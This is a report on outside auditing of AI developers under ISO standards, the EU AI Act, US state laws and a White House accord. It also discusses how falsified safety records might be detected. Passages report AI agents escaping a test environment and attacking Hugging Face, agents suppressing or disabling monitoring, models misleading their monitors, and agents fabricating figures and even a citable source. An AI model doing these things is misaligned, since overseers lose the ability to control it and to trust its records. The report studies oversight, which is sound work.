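The commercial relationship between audit firms and compliance platforms adds another risk. A platform may send a firm hundreds of clients, so the firm has more to lose by displeasing the platform than by displeasing any one client. AICPA's ethics guidance on these platforms covers referrals and advertising as well as audit evidence, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

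These risks are a reason to change how auditors use the software, not to go back to screenshots. An auditor could read the data through their own access to the client's cloud account instead of relying on the platform's summary. The platform could mark any text the client accepted unchanged. IANS advises companies to ask their platform provider what the auditor can see and at what stage, and to check the evidence behind five to ten randomly chosen controls. For board minutes, the check could simply be a phone call to one of the directors.

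## Which outside audits AI developers face

The reports that companies obtained through Delve concerned ordinary information security, even when the client made AI products. An information security audit checks controls such as password rules, but it need not examine whether an AI developer's models could help somebody build a weapon, or who would stop a release if they could. Newer standards, laws and pledges address these questions, but most date from 2023 or later and several have yet to take effect.

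### Auditing the company and testing the model

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to test every new model for knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and a named executive to approve the result before release. A management-system auditor checks whether this happened by reading the test report, comparing its date with the release date, looking for the executive's approval, and asking staff what they would have done if the model had failed. A model tester, by contrast, asks the model about pathogens and measures its answers.

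A management audit and a test of the model can give opposite results. A developer may follow its procedure perfectly but use a test so easy that a dangerous model passes, while a careless developer may skip the test and release a model that happens to be harmless. A test result also goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or removes a safeguard, whereas a management audit should give some confidence that the developer will test again. However, the management auditor depends more on records written by the developer.

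An American executive order of June 2026 concerns only the models. Newsday (2026) reported that the federal government can vet the most advanced systems for national-security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees to take part. Officials could do this without checking how the developer manages safety, including whether its safety committee meets. Most of the arrangements below examine that management, and their auditors could do much of the job without running a model.

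### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It has the same basic structure as the quality standard ISO 9001. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Unlike ISO 9001, it also requires the company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

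An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the information given to users. The company decides which of them it needs and justifies its choices, including any omissions, in a document called a statement of applicability.

The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or a test that a model must pass. Two developers could both hold the certificate even if one refused to release a model that gives any useful help with a cyberattack and the other released models that give a good deal of help. ISO 9001 also leaves such decisions to the company, but a steel buyer can ask for steel that meets a product standard as well. There is no widely accepted equivalent for the most advanced AI models.

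The certificate covers different things at different companies. AWS holds it for some of its AI services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced certification in January 2025. Microsoft followed in March with a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that runs mainly on models other companies trained. A certificate for such an assistant is little evidence of how those companies decide whether to release their models.

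### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for certifiers

Certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 must follow the general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since 2025 they have also had to follow a supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, India's accreditor for certifiers, quotes many of the new clauses in a form for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) DOCUMENTATION REVIEW REPORT*.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

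One year is little preparation for judging a company that builds the most advanced models. The certifier can add a technical expert to the team, but an auditor must accompany the expert. The team leader may also have little experience of AI audits, because until the end of 2027 three information-security audits can count in place of three audits against ISO/IEC 42001.

The rules on audit time are firmer. The certifier calculates the time from an annex and may divide it among the team, but may not reduce the total. This rule would not have allowed the Shanxi certifier to shorten an audit because its team was experienced. The certifier must also schedule extra time if it needs to evaluate the correction of a nonconformity. Certifiers may not outsource these audits or advise the same client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

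Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client whether any relevant information, including source code and raw data, is too confidential to show. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. The rule is sensible because it exposes a refusal before anyone issues a certificate. But the client chooses and pays the certifier, so the certifier has a financial reason to decide that it can do without the withheld information.

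In the second stage of the initial audit, the auditors must confirm that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They must also judge whether the client has identified the controls it needs, which gives them some grounds for challenging a risk assessment that omits an obvious danger. They may ask to watch staff repeat a model test, but the rules do not require this.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified. Certifiers also need insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. That could be expensive for a certifier whose client earns tens of billions of dollars a year, but the requirement is understandable after the PIP litigation.

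If a developer shows its certifier false records, the general rules on suspending and withdrawing certificates apply. The developer could lose its certificate, and some customers as a result, but ISO cannot fine it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a management system. Providers are companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and sell it or put it into service under their own name. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and border control. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also be high-risk.

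Article 17 of the EU AI Act lists 13 elements of a quality management system, including design control, data management, incident reporting, and testing before, during and after development. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with Article 17. The Act presumes compliance only if a provider follows harmonised European standards that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for Article 17.

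Most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Under Annex VI of the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Nobody outside the company has to examine a recruitment system before it goes on sale. The lawmakers explain in recital 125 that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while the risks of using AI in recruitment or education were of a different kind, so the Act limits outside assessment at least at first. Their concern about capacity was reasonable, as the later shortage of certifiers for medical devices suggested.

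Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise an outside certifier must assess the system under Annex VII. AI in products that already require a certifier, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for those products.

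Annex VII combines a management audit with an examination of the AI system, in roughly this order:

1. The provider applies to a certifier of its choice and submits its quality-management documents and the system's technical documentation.
2. The certifier judges whether the management system meets Article 17.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection.
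4. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the certifier must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. If all other reasonable means of verification have failed, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
6. After certification, it carries out periodic audits, for which the provider must open the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system. The certifier may test the system again during these audits.

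These are much stronger rights than an ISO auditor has. The fourth step matters most because it requires a certifier that is dissatisfied with the company's evidence to obtain independent evidence. But Annex VII does not require unannounced visits, which the EU had already made compulsory for many medical devices. The provider normally picks the certifier and pays its fees. It cannot choose if police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the biometric system, because a public authority then acts as the certifier.

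Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to four years for the listed high-risk uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. If the certifier finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by the certifier's deadline. Like ISO's rules, the article does not make deceit a separate ground for taking these steps.

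Article 99 sets a separate fine for companies that give a certifier or national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 100 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

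None of this will produce much evidence soon. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date applies to the listed uses, which include biometrics, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products.

### General-purpose models in the EU

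The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which attract most of the public concern about AI developers. Their developers do not need an Article 17 management system or a certificate for the model itself. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model may have to comply with the high-risk rules, but its assessment covers the tool, not the model.

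The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. There are exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has searched for an evaluator and found none.

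The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers directly. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not sufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This resembles the Gujarat trial more than ordinary certification does, because the developer does not choose the evaluator. But these evaluations happen only when a particular need arises, so a developer could go years without one.

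The fine for supplying false information is also higher than for high-risk systems, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is greater. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

### Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require regular outside audits of large AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires these developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in early July 2026.

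Illinois SB 315 builds on California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) and a similar New York law. Those laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents and self-reported compliance to independent verification. An Illinois auditor must check whether the developer's processes operate in practice, much as a management-system auditor does in the second stage of a certification audit.

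The developer selects and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must be competent and independent, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must also show the auditor unredacted material, which matters because the public may see only an edited version of the developer's safety documents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) adds that this access is subject to security protocols and that the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied.

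A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from promising an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient because the developer can hire someone else next year. The word "substantially" could also cause disagreement. If a developer skipped one of 20 promised tests, an auditor might reasonably call that substantial compliance, unless the skipped test checked whether the model would help with biological weapons.

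The act also bans materially false statements, except those made in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would probably apply if a developer lied to its auditor about following its framework, although a court might have to decide whether it covers private statements to an auditor. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of that revenue. The European maximum for misleading a certifier is more than 30 times that percentage.

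The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if it leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An auditor could look for such incidents in a developer's internal logs and check whether the developer reported them.

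The audit duty and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028. The act's whistleblower rules apply a year earlier. Insiders exposed some of the longest frauds in the Japanese cases, so these rules may matter more than the audits for a while.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three frontier laws similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice. The second view seems more useful for audits, since a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for Illinois.

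### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about the people who audit AI, but neither requires developers to hire them.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor submits contact details, any accreditations and a standard operating procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. The text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), does not require an entrance exam. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

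The conduct rules are stricter. An auditor may not assess its own earlier work for the client, and may not assign anyone to the audit who, as the client's employee, had a material role in the audited subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

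AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access. The audit report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which should make it harder to present a superficial audit as a thorough one. But the auditor is required to give the report to the client, and neither of them is required to publish it. Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least 10 years, so an investigator could later find out what they saw.

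The sanctions apply only to auditors. Anyone can report misconduct through the state's website, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Accountants follow their own professional rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The law could help against a careless or complicit auditor. It does not penalize a developer that deceives an honest auditor, although other laws might.

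The second law, SB 813, concerns a more select group, independent verification organisations. A state agency must write the rules for recognising them by January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they need expertise in assessing an AI system or model's risks and in choosing how to measure those risks. This requirement comes closer to model testing than anything in AB 1405. The assessed company may pay them a reasonable market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

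When the agency writes rules for suspending or removing an organisation, it must consider conflicts of interest, poor documentation, and material misrepresentations in the organisation's application or audit reports. The requirement resembles ANAB's policy on certifiers that deceive it, but has no fixed deadlines unless the agency adds them.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer might still want an audit because, under the law, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody sues claiming that an AI system harmed them. The claimant's lawyer therefore has a reason to ask what the auditor was shown.

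### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it creates no new regulatory requirements. The document is one page long and has four layers, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* sets out:

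- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

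The outside audit is mostly a management-system audit, although a company could also ask an outside evaluator to test its safeguards by attacking them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor for now. The audited companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help decide what a good audit is.

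Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord sets no penalty for a company that misleads its auditor, though the company's own board might object. The signatories accept that governments could later turn the measures into law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

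Some of the signatories had already promised outsiders closer access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that his first proposal was to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies, and that Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment.

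An embedded evaluator would presumably spend months inside a company and see decisions as staff make them, while a certifier's auditor might read about them a year later. This could also create the kind of closeness that the Paris judges criticised between TÜV Rheinland France and PIP. Much depends on the contract, especially who can end it and whether the evaluator may publish findings the company dislikes.

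Both companies signed the accord 17 days after the essay, and it is the most visible step since. It is weaker than the pledges because it accepts any external auditor or evaluator, including one who visits only briefly. As far as is known, neither company had named its embedded evaluators or published the terms of their access by early October 2026.

### The regimes compared

In this table, a dash means that the regime has no rule of its own on the point.

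| Regime | Main subject of the audit | Who picks and pays | Access | If the developer gives false information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Management system | Developer | Certifier decides whether it can do without confidential material | Certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate | In use |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Management system and AI system | Developer, except for certain public users | Premises and data; the model itself as a last resort | Fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | From December 2027 for biometrics |
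| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | AI Office evaluates, or the Commission appoints experts | Model and source code on request | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | Developer; fee may not depend on the result | Unredacted material, under security protocols | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the ban on false statements applies | Audits from 2028 |
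| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Developer, if it wants an audit | No right of access, but the report must state any gaps | — | Register from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Risks of AI systems and models | Developer, if it wants an assessment; fee may not depend on the result | — | — | Rules due by January 2028 |
| White House accord | Safety controls and monitoring | Developer | — | — | Signed September 2026; voluntary |
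| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the contract | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | Pledged September 2026 |

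## What falsified records would mean for certifying AI developers

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer falsifying its safety-management records. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone outside these companies has had enough access to notice. Predictions of how a certifier would cope with such a case therefore have to rely on comparisons with falsification at concrete plants, implant makers and laboratories.

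### Accusations that come close

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* adds that, according to his office, OpenAI had assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

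A misleading assurance to the public is serious, but it is different from a falsified record, such as a log of supervision that never took place. Press reports of the complaint do not mention any falsified records.

In 2025, a former employee of the French developer Mistral made a different accusation, alleging that the company had misrepresented a model's benchmark results and concealed that it had copied abilities from a model by DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, according to the OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025). The claim is unproven and concerns the model's quality, not Mistral's safety management.

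Google's case involved missing information. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without details of the safety testing. Google could have done every test and still published the results late.

### Who could contradict each record

An auditor of an AI developer would rely on roughly six kinds of record. Companies divide the work differently, so the table describes a typical arrangement.

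| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Safety-testing staff and their test software | The testers, their managers and database administrators | An outside evaluator who repeats the test, or outside experts who marked the answers |
| Risk assessments | Safety staff | The authors and managers who edit drafts | Outside reviewers with an earlier draft, or staff who disagreed |
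| Release approvals | An executive or committee | The executive's office and document administrators | Customers with records of their first use of the model, or board members |
| Incident logs | Security staff and monitoring software | Managers who classify incidents, and system administrators | The victim, customers, the cloud provider or staff |
| Access logs | Software | System administrators | The cloud provider or the supplier of the login system |
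| Training-run logs | Software and engineers | Engineers who run the computing clusters | The cloud provider, from usage and billing records |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 sources that an outside reviewer could use and rates how confidential each one is. Organisation charts and signed statements by managers get a low rating, while evaluation results and system logs get a high one. A developer will therefore hand over descriptions of itself more readily than the data that could contradict them. An inquiry to an outside party, such as a firm that the developer claims to have consulted, is a useful exception. It could contradict the developer's account, but it has a low confidentiality rating and takes the auditor only a phone call.

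Risk assessments are the hardest of these records to check because they consist largely of judgement. If an author writes "low risk" while privately believing otherwise, there may be no other record that contradicts it. The auditor can still check the facts behind the judgement and compare the assessment with earlier drafts. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss model, outsiders commented on drafts of the risk assessment. If they kept their copies, they could prove it if OpenAI later rewrote those drafts.

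Outside victims are often the best source for checking a developer's incident logs. Koch (2026) and two other critics of OpenAI wrote in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that the company disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But many incidents have no outside victim. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported that tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails were under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most occurred during internal safety tests, and most results were not public. California's attorney general, by contrast, counts at least 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

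The two figures measure different things, which is a problem for an auditor too. A developer can keep its incident log short without falsifying any entries by setting a high threshold for what counts as an incident. The auditor should ask for the cases the developer rejected as well as those it logged.

The cloud provider could check the training-run logs because it knows how much computing time it sold. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, and some other developers rent computers from companies that have invested in those developers. An auditor would have to be as cautious about such a provider's figures as about Aso Concrete's cement invoices, if those invoices came from Aso's parent company.

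### A safety test with a false date

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to test every model for knowledge of dangerous pathogens before release. The developer releases a model on 3 March, but the testers are behind schedule and don't run the test until 9 March. The model passes. A manager then backdates the test report to 27 February and the approval to 28 February, before the certifier's auditor arrives in September.

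A developer might release a dozen models a year, so the auditor can read every release file instead of sampling. But the falsified file is complete and its dates are in the right order, so q in the detection formula is close to zero for an auditor who only compares dates.

Repeating the test would not help much either. It would show whether the model is dangerous, but not when the developer first found out.

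The auditor has better options:

- The test report should identify the exact version of the model. If engineers created that version on 5 March to fix a fault, nobody can have tested it on 27 February.
- If outside biologists marked the model's answers, they know when they received them, and their invoice has a date.
- The employee who ran the test may remember a hectic week after the release. The auditor should ask in private.
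- The cloud provider may have a record of the individual computing job.

The provider's monthly totals would be useless for detecting a test that ran ten days late. If the test asked 500 questions 20 times each and every answer took 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), it used 30 million tokens. For a company that processes a trillion tokens a day, that is 0.003% of one day's work. By contrast, PIP's purchases of approved gel fell to zero, which any buyer's ledger would show.

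For six days the public used a model that nobody had tested for this danger, though the manager may feel that the false date did no harm. If the model had failed on 9 March, the manager would have had to withdraw it or falsify the result too. Recording the true date would have led to a nonconformity, a correction and probably a better schedule.

The explanation could also be innocent. Perhaps the testers tested an earlier version on 27 February, repeated the test on the released version on 9 March, and reported the second results with the first date. The certifier could not distinguish this mistake from deceit using the report alone. It would need both sets of raw results, and the framework would have to state which version the developer must test.

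So far, only the company has deceived anyone. If the report named the version of 5 March and the auditor overlooked it, the auditor was careless, much as the French judges thought TÜV was about PIP's purchases. An auditor who noticed the problem and suggested a more convenient date would be helping to produce the false evidence.

### What carries over from older industries

The most obvious difference is that AI systems change quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions about a system can become misleading within days or weeks. Even a looser filter or a new tool can change how the model behaves.

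A yearly audit can still work for the management system, since committees and procedures change more slowly than software. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. AI is easier to audit than concrete in one respect, because an exact copy of a model does not age. An auditor could retest the March version years later if the developer had kept the model with its filters and settings.

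Auditors are scarce for AI as well as for medical devices, and the shortage in AI is probably worse. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. METR, a non-profit that tests models, had between 21 and 50 staff. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the large accounting firms, which they rate high on experience with compliance reviews but low on AI, with specialist evaluators, which they rate the opposite way.

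Specialist auditors would also find it hard to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven that want an audit.

Banks and defence contractors also have secrets to protect, and they let outsiders in under strict conditions. Reviewers can work on the premises, on monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the material. The stakes are higher for AI developers because a thief could copy a model's weights and run the model without its safeguards. Developers have reason to worry about letting outsiders in. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

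But a developer with something to hide can give the same reason for refusing access, and the auditor may be unable to tell the difference. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. This would at least give developers a reason to grant access.

The comparison is weakest where it depends on a product standard, because the most advanced AI models have none. Two honest evaluators may get different results because one is better at eliciting correct answers from the model. A gap between the developer's figure and an outsider's is therefore weaker evidence of falsification than a gap between two readings from the same chimney. Before accusing anyone, the outsider would have to repeat the developer's test on the same version of the model with the same settings.

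Vague promises also reduce the need to lie. According to Homewood and colleagues, the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as speculative. A developer that promises only to "consider" outside advice can keep that promise by discussing the advice briefly in a meeting. Once laws and standards require specific tests by set dates, a developer that misses them will have something to gain from a false record. Falsification could therefore become more common as the rules improve, even if developers become no less honest.

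### Records that AI systems produce

Older industries offer less guidance on records written by AI. Automatic recording of the kind Kobe Steel planned helps only if the machine does not invent anything, and OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its models did. In one, described in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. Another agent, which needed a web page to support its answer, uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that upload as its source.

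The second case should worry auditors more because they expose false records by looking for an outside source. In this case, the system that wrote the answer had also produced the source. An auditor would have to check when the source appeared and who could write to it.

The logs themselves may be unreliable. California's complaint cites an OpenAI report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, citing Axios, adds that some unreleased models gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with what OpenAI has published.

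If an AI agent invents a test log and no employee knows, the certifier should treat it as a nonconformity, like a faulty instrument, rather than as falsification by the company. It becomes falsification by the company if an employee discovers that the log was invented and gives it to the auditor anyway. The problem with this distinction is that managers who never check what their agents write can truthfully deny knowing that it is false. A certifier can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to check a sample of AI-written records against data that the agents cannot edit.

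### Withdrawing a certificate from a firm with few substitutes

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so losing a certificate would embarrass a developer but not stop it from selling. Customers who have built software on its model would need time and money to switch to another, and might decide to stay, which would limit the developer's financial loss. Some of Kobe Steel's customers kept buying after it lost the JIS mark.

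The opposite problem arises if contracts or laws require the certificate. Losing it could then force hospitals and government offices to stop using a model at short notice, even if the false record had nothing to do with their work. A certifier might therefore hesitate to act, and a developer that expected this would have less reason to fear discovery.

Milder sanctions would be more credible. ISO already allows a certifier to remove part of a business from the certificate. Homewood and colleagues discuss whether a developer should delay certain actions, such as its next release, until it complies in the most important areas. In the case of the false test date, for example, the developer could keep serving its current customers but release nothing new until an outsider had checked its earlier tests. The delay would hurt it considerably in a fast-moving market.

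### Proposals for stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with longer audits and deeper access at each step. Their cost estimates are rough. The last column shows how their descriptions apply to the false test date.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Chance of finding the false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Slight, because auditors largely accept the company's statements |
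| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Moderate, if they examine that release and its logs |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Good, because they follow release decisions as they happen |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Very good, because the logs reveal tampering |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 for developers of advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledged that audits at these two levels are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. A customer therefore cannot infer from a passed level 1 audit that anyone has checked whether the developer's records are genuine.

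Developers will object that the higher levels are expensive and intrusive. Cost is a minor obstacle for the largest developers, since $5 million is 0.05% of $10 billion in annual revenue. Intrusion is a better objection, but a developer could limit it at first by letting an auditor follow one release from the first test to the final approval.

Homewood and colleagues propose that developers break each commitment in their safety framework into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For a commitment to keep a safety assessment accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it and a quarterly review of threats. More controls could lead to more ceremonial adoption. Their fuller versions of the review would reduce this risk, because the reviewer could follow a piece of work from start to finish, sit in on meetings and interview staff as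 well as read the forms. Their "minimalist" version relies on little more than documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, so it would have little chance of catching a falsifier.

Insiders exposed the fraud at Aso Concrete and the invented meetings at the Japanese health institute, so protecting whistleblowers is probably the cheapest improvement available. California and EU rules already include some protection, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI developers (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Brundage and colleagues also propose rewarding whistleblowers financially, at least at the highest level of assurance.

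OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after it signed the White House accord. One of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The researchers deny it, and one says he was told that he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations. It is unclear who is right, but either way, colleagues who followed the dispute may be more guarded when an auditor questions them.

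Employers can fairly object that employees could use a right to speak to outsiders to leak trade secrets. The audit contract could meet most of this objection by naming the people at the certifier whom any employee may contact about safety records, and binding those people to secrecy. The right would not protect an employee who went to a journalist instead.

**Logs that reveal tampering.** In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The developer could still recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider has to hold a copy of the latest code. Suppose the developer in the example had sent that code to its certifier every evening. In March, the manager could not have inserted a test dated 27 February without contradicting a code the certifier already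 had. The certifier could not read the log's contents from the code, so it would learn nothing confidential.

Like automatic recording, such a log preserves false entries along with true ones, and it omits any test the developer never entered. But it makes falsifying a result harder, because the manager would have had to invent the result in February, before knowing what the real test would show. Brundage and colleagues place tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure at level 4. A log that covered only safety tests and release approvals should be much simpler, and a developer could probably start one now.

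**Letting someone else choose the auditor.** In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly when researchers assigned them to plants and a central fund paid them. Brundage and colleagues consider similar arrangements for AI, in which insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry would pay the auditors. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

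A regulator could choose auditors at random from a short list it had vetted in advance, and let a developer reject an auditor who had a conflict of interest. This could answer developers who object that they cannot open their most valuable secrets to a stranger, or that there are too few good auditors for a lottery. Even with four names on the list, the developer could not pick the most lenient auditor, and the auditor would not have to please the developer to get next year's work. Random assignment would help less when a developer deceives an honest auditor, though an auditor who does not depend on the developer for work might ask harder questions.

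Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. It could have a second auditor repeat a finished audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. This would expose careless and complicit auditors. To catch a deceitful developer as well, the second auditor should start with sources the developer does not control, such as the biologists who marked the answers. Creating the body would probably require a law. The industry might also gain too much influence over it, so Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both AI and auditing a strong presence on its board. Until the body exists, they want investors, insurers and others to pay for independent, published assessments of how good the audits are.
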